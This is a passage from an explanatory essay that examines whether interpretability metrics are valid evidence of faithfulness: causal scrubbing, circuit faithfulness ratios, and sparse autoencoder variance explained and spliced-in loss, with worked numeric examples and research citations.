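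This problem doesn't arise if the maps have to be linear, so the result doesn't refute the published work that uses rotations. But it does mean that a high IIA is evidence only when combined with an assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is not encoded linearly. Bricken and colleagues kept their SAE encoder simple because of a similar worry.

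A low IIA is also ambiguous. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers may miss real causal structure if they test the wrong alignments.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced, tests an explanation by replacing activations in ways that the explanation implies should not matter. Suppose the explanation is that unit A matters only through whether x is above 3. Then the experimenter should be able to replace A's activation on the input (5, 6) with its activation on (8, 0), because x is above 3 in both. If the explanation treats a unit as irrelevant, the experimenter can replace its activation with one from any input. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements at once as the explanation allows, and measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

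This exposes "A only", which treats B as irrelevant. On (1, 1) the network should answer no, but copying B from (5, 5) changes the answer to yes. Scrubbing does not expose "Counting", because inputs with the same count always leave N in the same state. Geiger and colleagues explain that scrubbing is a weaker test than theirs because it uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to copy from and never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

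Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Scores were scaled so that 100% corresponded to the intact network's loss and 0% to the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. The score fell because the full version was more specific and so permitted more replacements. Vague explanations therefore have an advantage under this metric, and scores are hard to compare unless the explanations are about equally specific.

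The other test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored only 35%. Redwood Research expanded the account to let information flow along several more paths, which raised the score to 86%. The metric was useful here because it showed that the simple account was badly incomplete.

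False explanations can also pass scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them a unit detects. The same problem arises with doctors and men in Lee and colleagues' imagined translation model. An explanation can also score too high if it leaves out parts of the network that work against the behaviour.

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that the scores were harder to interpret than expected: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review of the work, he still considered it by far the most reasonable metric of its kind. But he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and he thought researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. That may be the better policy, but the case of the random highlights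 shows that success at a task differs from faithfulness.

### Faithfulness as a ratio

Researchers who study circuits often use "faithfulness" for something narrower, which is how much of the network's performance on a task remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this ratio for a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that performs indirect object identification. A logit is the score that a network gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The faithfulness of the circuit is

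100 × (ablated network's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John") / (full network's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John")

The original researchers reported 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the way of measuring it:

- Ablating connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of with a mean, lowered it.
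- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others scored below 0%, which means the ablated network preferred the wrong name. Miller and colleagues were particularly concerned that the combination closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

The score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the ablated network's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 100%, although the ablated network matches the full one on neither prompt. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave much higher scores for the real circuit, and that a few individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands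 of percent.

Some of this variation is ordinary unreliability, since the circuit doesn't depend on the order of averaging. But other choices change what the score measures. Setting a component to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Setting it to its mean over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between them, such as which name it should be. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

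Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny networks compiled from known programs. In one network, a connection carried information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection is necessary if ablating it means setting it to zero, but not if it means copying its value from another input. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it with the same kind of ablation that the methods used. So the ratio can be informative, but only when researchers report exactly what they ablated and how. Loss recovered is a similar ratio.

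Even a stable ratio of 100% would not show the steps the model takes. According to Geiger and colleagues, ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not describe how it does so.

### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu argue that these are all cases of one problem, which is that validating a claim is not the same as identifying it. In econometrics, data identify a causal claim if, together with stated assumptions, they rule out the alternatives. Validation shows only that the data fit the claim. "Counting" fits the swaps perfectly, but the swaps do not identify it, since "Neither" fits them equally well.

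Each interpretability method depends on assumptions. For experiments that copy activations between inputs, the assumption is that the copied activation doesn't work through a parallel route. For claims based on SAEs, the assumptions are that the dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative, that each latent is a single indivisible concept, and that no relevant feature is missing. If a researcher amplifies a latent and the output changes, this shows that the latent has an effect, but it doesn't test any of these assumptions.

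In their audits, Lin and Liu also counted how often papers confuse the two. They chose the first ten papers deliberately, to cover several methods. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separately stating the necessary assumptions, three did so in part, and two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the metric and the claim separate. None of the ten included a test that could have falsified its assumptions, though three included some analysis of what would happen if the assumptions were wrong. A single coder made all these judgements.

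In the audit, two coders checked 30 papers for the same substitution. They found it in 19 papers under a strict rule for settling their disagreements and in 26 under a lenient one. The 19 included all six papers on SAEs but only two of the seven on activation patching. Chance-corrected agreement between the coders was moderate for the type of causal claim (0.56), falsifiability (0.52) and substitution (0.43), and low for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26).

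A more serious weakness is that these coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract cannot contain a section on identification assumptions, so the finding that none of the 30 papers had one was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu defend the approach as an audit of what readers see first. The ten papers that a coder searched in full are better evidence of what papers contain, but they are few and not a random sample.

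The argument doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They expect the objection that these sections will become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. Disclosure would show what the authors meant by "faithful", though it wouldn't make their explanation faithful.

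### Is faithfulness one construct?

Perhaps no metric could be valid for all of these meanings of "faithfulness". Geiger and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the correct metric depends on the situation. They suggest that, for safety, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation while others matter less. They still offer a common framework, in which a user chooses how to compare states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. LIME's measure, IIA and causal scrubbing are all special cases of this framework.

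The framework makes the metrics easier to compare, but not interchangeable. Even for a single metric, the score depends on the choice of inputs. "A only" had an IIA of 89% when the three kinds of input were equally common. If x and y were always either both above 3 or both not above 3, with each case equally common, the same explanation of the same network would score 75%. Reporting several results separately loses less information than combining them into one score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies separate tests to six published circuits to check whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary.

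The objection is right that no single score can measure every sense of faithfulness, but a metric still has to be valid for the claim it is used to support. The claim that an SAE's latents are the variables a model uses concerns faithfulness in the strongest sense, and evidence of faithfulness in a weaker sense supports it only indirectly.

Some failures are also stronger evidence against an explanation than others. If an explanation gives the wrong outputs on inputs it is supposed to cover, it must be wrong about something. But an explanation that loses information from the activation may still be faithful in the strongest sense, if the network never uses that information.

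## Does explaining more variance mean finding the model's own features?

Variance explained compares an SAE's reconstruction with the simplest possible guess, which is the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of an activation x, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than x̄ scores 0. Researchers usually compare SAEs at the same L0.

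### Common features count for more

Suppose a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. The feature is active with probability p, and when it is active it adds a length a in that direction. Its contribution to the variance of the activations is

p(1 − p)a²

An SAE with no latent for this feature can at best output the average along the feature's direction, so it loses exactly this amount.

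Suppose a model has 100 such features, each with p = 0.1 and a = 1. Each contributes 0.09 to the variance, for a total of 9. Another feature of the same size that is active on only one token in 100,000 would add about 0.00001. Missing this rare feature would lower variance explained by about 0.0001 percentage points, whereas missing a common feature would lower it by about 1 percentage point. The rare feature would have to be about 95 times as large to contribute as much as a common one.

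But an auditor may care most about a feature that is active on very few tokens, such as one involved in planning to deceive someone. Two SAEs could explain almost the same variance even if only one of them had a latent for that feature.

How common a feature is also depends on the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models on medical questions and answers. These explained about 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on broad text. The language models were the same, so they had the same features, and only how often each feature was active differed. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an SAE with a fixed number of latents uses them for the common patterns in its training text. They also cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the SAE with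 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

Besides this bias towards common features, an SAE with a good score may have latents that are not features at all. Gao and colleagues' limiting case, a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation, is an extreme example. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder one, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can rebuild any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with one. Both dictionaries explain all of the variance and the second has the lower L0, but only the first has latents that match the network's features.

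So the activations do not identify the dictionary unless further conditions hold. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a theorem by Donoho and Elad for the easier case where the dictionary is already known. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, measured by cosine similarity. If an activation is a sum of fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 directions, then no other sum of so few directions gives the same activation. With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active features, whereas SAEs for language models typically have dozens or hundreds of active latents. The theorem describes the worst case, so recovery may well succeed outside its range, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

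Knowing the dictionary may not tell us which latents should be active, either. Suppose the directions are east, north and north-east, and the activation lies two steps east and one step north. We can reach it with two steps east and one north, or with one step east and one diagonal step. Both routes use two directions and reach the same point. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, generalize this by proving that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also finds that perfect reconstruction and a correct dictionary do not guarantee correct latent values. It attributes the errors partly to overlap between directions and partly to instability in how the encoder and decoder interact.

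Sometimes an activation doesn't contain enough information to recover the strengths of the features that produced it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel, leaving 0.2 in the second feature's direction. An SAE with the correct dictionary gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second feature, originally the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. The SAE can't distinguish the two sets of strengths because both produce the same activation. Later layers that read only this activation can't distinguish them either.

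Cui and colleagues also prove that the best SAE is unique and recovers the features exactly in the limit where features are so rare that two are almost never active together. Language models are probably far from that limit. Nelson and colleagues give less extreme conditions for an SAE to be "identifiable", including low reconstruction error and a wide variety of combinations of active latents. Identifiable here means that repeated training gives nearly the same result, which is necessary for finding the model's own features but does not prove that an SAE has found them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2026) presents a training algorithm with theoretical guarantees of recovery. Recovery is therefore possible in principle, but high variance explained does not show that the conditions for it hold.

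### Sparsity can reward the wrong dictionary

Absorption, as when a latent for female words stops responding to "Lily", shows that training can favor a wrong dictionary even when a correct one would reconstruct perfectly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the effect, reproduced it with four artificial features at right angles to one another. When the features were active independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. But when the second feature could be active only if the first was, just as the word "short" can be present only if a word starting with S is, the first latent stayed off whenever the second feature was active, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features.

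When both features are active with strength 1, the mixture has a lower sparsity penalty than the correct dictionary. The correct dictionary needs two latents with values of 1, so its penalty is proportional to 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two features needs a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so they explain the same variance, and the wrong one has a lower L0 because it uses one latent instead of two.

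Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to respond to words that start with S but was silent on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. Ablating the "short" latent greatly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. If they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent before ablating it, the ablation had little effect. This suggests that the model was using the general information about the letter, which the SAE had stored in a latent for one word.

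"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more common in wider and sparser SAEs. If a latent for deception had similar gaps, an auditor monitoring it would miss cases without warning.

Training with too low an L0 has a related effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created 50 orthogonal features whose activations were correlated, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. An SAE that can use only five latents at a time reconstructs better if each latent also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. If two features seldom occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

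Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the correct features into an SAE and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE with mixed latents. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would reject the correct dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, although many latents in their experiments remained correct.

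Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate about 200 for the layers they studied in two small models, based on how much the latents overlap and how well a few of them can classify text. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate is uncertain, and they say their measure of overlap is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one.

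More data would not necessarily fix these problems. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the sparse reconstruction objective can itself favour merging, splitting and absorption, even with unlimited data.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested how often this goes wrong when the SAE has the right width and L0. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 features, with somewhat varying strengths, and each feature was active independently of the others. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, and compared every true feature with the most similar latent direction.

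They ran the experiment with two sets of feature frequencies. In one, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. In the other, meant to be more realistic, the frequencies ranged from about 6% down to about 0.0003%.

| Design | Variance explained, equal frequencies | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Variance explained, unequal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
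| TopK | not stated in the text | 99.9% | about 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | about 67% | 3 of 3,200 | about 71% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | about 67% | almost none | about 71% | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none | about 71% | 7–9% |

When some features were more frequent than others, the SAEs mainly recovered the most common ones, as we would expect from the formula for variance. The most common 8% of features account for a little over half of the variance, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

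Frequency can't explain the results when every feature is equally common. BatchTopK's three recovered features carry only about 0.1% of the variance, so latents that matched no feature closely must account for nearly all of the 67%. This is possible because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. The best of 3,200 random directions typically accounts for about a tenth of an activation's squared length, and 20 directions chosen one after another can account for most of it.

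TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, which the other designs failed to do. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions, whereas BatchTopK applies its limit only on average. But when feature frequencies were unequal, variance explained did not reflect TopK's success. TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs while explaining practically the same amount of variance.

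Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to language models. They call its earlier success an artefact of the simplified data because, on real activations, TopK SAEs with some weights frozen at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones. That conclusion seems too strong, since similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to find the right features if the scores do not measure whether an SAE has found them.

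The artificial data also leave out correlations between features. Absorption requires these correlations, so Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder. When they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated artificial features, TopK again recovered the features best. However, real networks may be easier in one respect, because the directions in this test were random, whereas Elhage and colleagues saw small networks arrange their features in regular patterns that limit interference. The recovery rates of 7–9% are therefore not estimates for language models.

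The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of artificial data in 768 dimensions, with between 3,072 and 12,288 features. Recovery was generally high when the features were few and similar in frequency, and it fell sharply as their number grew or their frequencies became more unequal. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a search for the best latent values for each activation, and made some other changes to training, they recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings. They say it is unclear which setting most resembles a real model.

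### Do wider dictionaries get closer?

Wider SAEs usually explain more variance, so they can seem to come closer to the complete list of features. Leask and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 Small with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents. Mean squared error fell from 2.72 for the narrowest SAE to 1.14 for the widest, while L0 rose only from about 35 to 44.

They moved latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones to see where the improvement came from. A latent that reduced the narrower SAE's error carried information that SAE had lacked, while one that increased the error mostly repeated information already there. Latents with no close match in the narrower dictionary tended to reduce the error. By that test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were missing from a narrower SAE with 768 latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

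Wider dictionaries find new things, but some of their other latents seemed to be combinations of latents from narrower dictionaries. Leask and colleagues examined these by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. The second SAE represented each of the 49,152 directions using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

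This is good evidence that many latents share meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the network builds Einstein from those parts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and any SAE would have produced some decomposition, whether or not the network uses those parts. The network could have a single feature for Einstein whose direction happens to be close to those for related ideas. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique, complete list of indivisible features exists. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they recommend choosing the width that best suits the task. If they are right, no width is correct for every purpose, so a rise in variance explained doesn't show that a dictionary is approaching the correct width.

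### Is good reconstruction at least necessary?

People who use variance explained can accept most of this criticism and still hold, as Karvonen and colleagues do, that an SAE has to score well on it. An SAE with all of the model's features and a good encoder should reconstruct activations well, so one that reconstructs them badly must be missing something. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) noted that reconstruction alone proves little, since copying the input gives perfect reconstruction, but also that better reconstruction had previously gone along with better interpretability scores.

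Some of Choi and colleagues' results support this reply. The table shows results for two designs on artificial data where all features were equally common. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its matching latent, so 1 is perfect. For the last column, the researchers kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder's output with latent values optimised for each activation.

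| Design | True features | L0 | Recovery | Variance explained | Variance explained with optimised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3,072 | 60 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 60 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| ReLU | 3,072 | 67 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 77 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 63 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Within each design, variance explained fell along with recovery, so TopK's low score was some indication that it had failed to find the features. Variance explained was less reliable for comparing designs. With 6,144 features, TopK explained slightly more variance than ReLU and used fewer latents, so it would rank higher in an ordinary comparison, but its dictionary was worse. The optimised values show that ReLU had found nearly the right directions, but its encoder assigned them poor values.

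To judge a dictionary, a researcher could therefore optimise the latent values before computing variance explained. This would remove some of the encoder's errors from the score, but not the bias towards common features or the advantage of mixed latents when L0 is too low. An auditor who relies on the encoder's output would still need to know about its errors.

An SAE with a nearly complete dictionary, an accurate encoder and a high enough L0 must reconstruct well. A low score therefore suggests that at least one of these is missing, but doesn't show which. It also isn't evidence against any particular latent. A dictionary of a thousand real but very rare features would explain almost none of the variance, even though every latent matched a feature of the model.

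## Does keeping the model's loss low show that what matters was kept?

Variance explained weights errors of equal size equally, even if one changes the network's output and another doesn't. Spliced-in loss measures the effect on the output. To compute it, a researcher runs the network on ordinary text up to the SAE's layer, replaces each activation with its reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers as usual. The network's predictions usually get worse, and cross-entropy loss is the most common measure of how much worse.

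The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. If the average loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2 nats, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token falls from about 0.14 to 0.11.

The loss on a token depends only on the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the intact network gives "he" 80%, "she" 10% and "they" 10%, and the splice swaps the figures for "he" and "she". If the next word is "they", the loss is the same as before, although the network's top prediction has changed from "he" to "she". Gao and colleagues therefore also report the KL divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities across all tokens. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the intact network's probability and q is the spliced network's. In this example it is about 1.46 nats, and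 it would be zero if no probabilities had changed.

### Compared with what?

An increase of 0.2 nats is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often rescale it. Karvonen and colleagues use this formula in SAEBench:

loss recovered = (zero-ablated loss − spliced-in loss) / (zero-ablated loss − intact loss)

The zero-ablated loss is the loss when the experimenter replaces the activation with zeros. Suppose the intact loss is 2.0, the spliced-in loss is 2.2 and the zero-ablated loss is 12.0. Loss recovered is then 9.8/10, or 0.98. If the experimenter instead replaces the activation with its mean and the loss is 7.0, the same SAE scores 4.8/5, or 0.96. Its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 only because the baseline changed.

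Zero ablation is a very weak baseline. A network that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the zero-ablated network in this example does worse than guessing at random. Gao and colleagues object that even a very poor explanation can score well against such a baseline. They propose measuring the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced network. When they spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

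The two figures are compatible because late in training it takes a lot of compute to reduce the loss a little. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss from 2.2 to 2.0, an SAE that raises it back to 2.2 cancels the benefit of nine-tenths of the compute and still recovers 98% of the loss. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, got a similar result for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. With an SAE at one layer, the model's loss was close to that of a version trained on 10% of the data. This estimate is rough because the model's loss on their test prompts did not fall steadily during training.

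The compute figure gives a better sense of scale, but it doesn't mean the SAE has lost 90% of the features. Two models can have the same average loss but fail on different tokens, so the spliced network may have kept abilities that a less trained model never had.

These scores also usually come from a single SAE. Tracing a computation through several layers may require several SAEs at once, and their errors compound. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B. The loss was 3.55 nats with SAEs at three layers and 7.83 nats at seven.

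### Rare failures disappear in the average

Suppose an SAE omits a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, and the model's loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, which means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 150. The average loss rises by only 5/10,000, or 0.0005 nats. In the example with a zero-ablated loss of 12.0, loss recovered falls by 0.0005/10, or 0.00005, from 0.98 to 0.97995. No one would notice this change, however important those tokens were.

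Spliced-in loss shares the bias of variance explained towards whatever is common in the test text. Increases and decreases in the loss can also cancel in the average, because a bad reconstruction sometimes raises the probability of the right token by luck. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel like this, but averaging it still hides rare failures. Researchers could report the worst tokens separately, or measure the loss on texts chosen to contain the behaviour they are worried about. Choosing those texts requires some idea of what the behaviour looks like.

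### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors seemed to do more damage than their size would suggest. He ran GPT-2 Small on 2 million tokens and replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the output more at every layer, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so the difference wasn't caused by the sparsity penalty making reconstructions too short.

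Gurnee suggested several explanations. The SAEs might be leaving out features that are active on many tokens or that aren't single directions. They might need more training, or GPT-2 might be an odd model. The comparison with random points might also be unfair. If activations have 1,000 dimensions but the network uses only 500 of them, a random error spreads over all 1,000, so about half of its squared length has no effect. An SAE's error would fall mostly within the 500 dimensions where activations vary. If the change in the output grows with the square of the error, the SAE's error would then change the output about twice as much as a random error of the same size, even if there is nothing peculiar about it.

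The last explanation has held up best. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap and replaced the random errors with more realistic ones. They took the difference between two other activations and moved the original activation in that direction. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of features. These errors changed the output about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied considerably between layers.

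SAE errors do about as much damage as adding and removing real features at random, so they are probably not peculiar. We might expect this if the SAE has missed some of the features that the network uses.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. No map could do this if the error were pure noise. Across SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

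The linear part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider, so it probably includes features that wider SAEs would learn. At the middle layers Engels and colleagues studied, the nonlinear part stayed about the same over a large range of widths with L0 fixed. A better encoder barely reduced it. They suspect that most of it isn't made up of features that don't have a latent yet, though they can't say exactly what it is.

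They also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. Both parts therefore affect the network's output, and if nonlinear error persists, widening the SAE will not remove all of the added loss. Wider SAEs also tended to have their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones, so a wider SAE may improve the average while still reconstructing the same tokens worst.

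Even without reconstruction error, a list of active latents might leave something out. GPT-2's output hardly changes when an experimenter moves a real activation a short distance, so real activations sit on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from latents lacked these plateaus, even when they imitated some of the statistics and geometry of real combinations. The way latents combine seems to affect the network's output, and spliced-in loss doesn't test whether anyone has understood how they combine.

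### When variance explained and loss disagree

The two measures of reconstruction fidelity often agree. When Gao and colleagues varied only the width of their SAEs, the squared error predicted the increase in loss very well. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs had a lower spliced-in loss than the other designs.

Chen and colleagues separated loss from reconstruction more cleanly by changing the language model and leaving the SAE alone. They inserted Gemma Scope SAEs into Gemma 2 models and trained small additions to the layers after the SAE to bring the output closer to the original model's. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. Because the SAE received the same activations as before and produced the same reconstructions, its latents and variance explained could not have changed.

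Part of the gap in loss therefore depends on how well later layers handle imperfect input, which makes the score harder to use as a measure of the dictionary. A low loss in the adapted model may still be useful for studying or deploying that model, but it isn't evidence that the latents are the original model's variables.

Variance explained and the model's loss can also disagree because variance explained divides the error by the total variance. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares SAEs with eight active latents for two Pythia models. In the model with 70 million parameters, the squared error was 43.7 per token out of a total variance of 226.7, so the SAE explained 81%. In the model with 410 million, the error was larger, at 161.3, but the total variance was 4,131, so the SAE explained 96%. Splicing in the SAE's reconstructions raised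 the loss by 66% in the small model and by 76% in the large one.

The arithmetic shows how variance explained can rise while the absolute error gets worse. The loss comparison is much weaker evidence, because the uncertainty intervals overlap and the SAEs had little training. With 32 active latents and ten times as much training, the larger model also did better on loss.

### Training on the score

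If the loss matters more than the squared error, it seems natural to train SAEs on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for GPT-2 Small and a smaller model. They froze the language model, inserted the SAE's output into it, and trained the SAE to reduce both the KL divergence from the original predictions and the usual sparsity penalty. At the same L0, their SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did.

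The SAE might produce the right output through quite different activations in later layers, so Braun and colleagues trained another version with an extra penalty for changing those activations. The table compares three SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, chosen for their similar effects on the loss.

| What training tries to match | L0 | Increase in loss (nats) | Activations in later layers | Latents from another random seed |
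|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the SAE's layer (standard) | 69.4 | 0.145 | Closer to the original | Similar |
| Output (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much further from the original | Quite different |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | About as close as the standard SAE's | Similar |

SAEs trained end to end need fewer than half as many active latents as standard SAEs for the same loss, which suggests that many of a standard SAE's latents represent patterns that hardly affect the output. But when SAEs were trained only to match the network's output, different seeds led to similar outputs with quite different latents. These SAEs can't all have found the network's own set of variables, so a low loss doesn't show which dictionary is right, if any is.

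Braun and colleagues anticipated the objection that, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good reason to train SAEs this way, but it doesn't restore the score's value as evidence. Standard SAE training never uses the model's loss, so checking whether the loss stays low is a test the SAE could fail. End-to-end training searches for dictionaries that keep the loss low, and we should expect it to find some whether or not their latents are features. The version with the extra penalty has the same problem with later activations, since training targets those too.

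Evidence that what matters was kept has to come from measures that training didn't target, and the results on these are mixed. Braun and colleagues found that the latents of the version with the extra penalty were at least as interpretable as those of standard SAEs, judging by automatic interpretation scores. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations in the latents' directions, expecting end-to-end latents to influence the output more strongly. Latents trained only on the output influenced it least of the three types, though comparing the types at the same L0 may not have been fair.

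Adam Karvonen, a co-author of SAEBench, later tested the approach on Gemma 2 2B in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025). SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had a similar loss to SAEs trained end-to-end only in a short final stage, but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including the absorption test. Karvonen suggests that the order of the training data may be partly responsible. He adds that the latents of SAEs trained end-to-end from the start could be more faithful but harder for current tests to interpret. Since this second explanation is possible, neither the low loss nor the poor test results can show which SAEs are more faithful.

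The short final stage used 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run, and closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss. A very small correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of that improvement. Some of the difference in loss between two SAEs may therefore come from an error that is easy to fix, rather than from one of them having found more features.

### Splicing in the explanation

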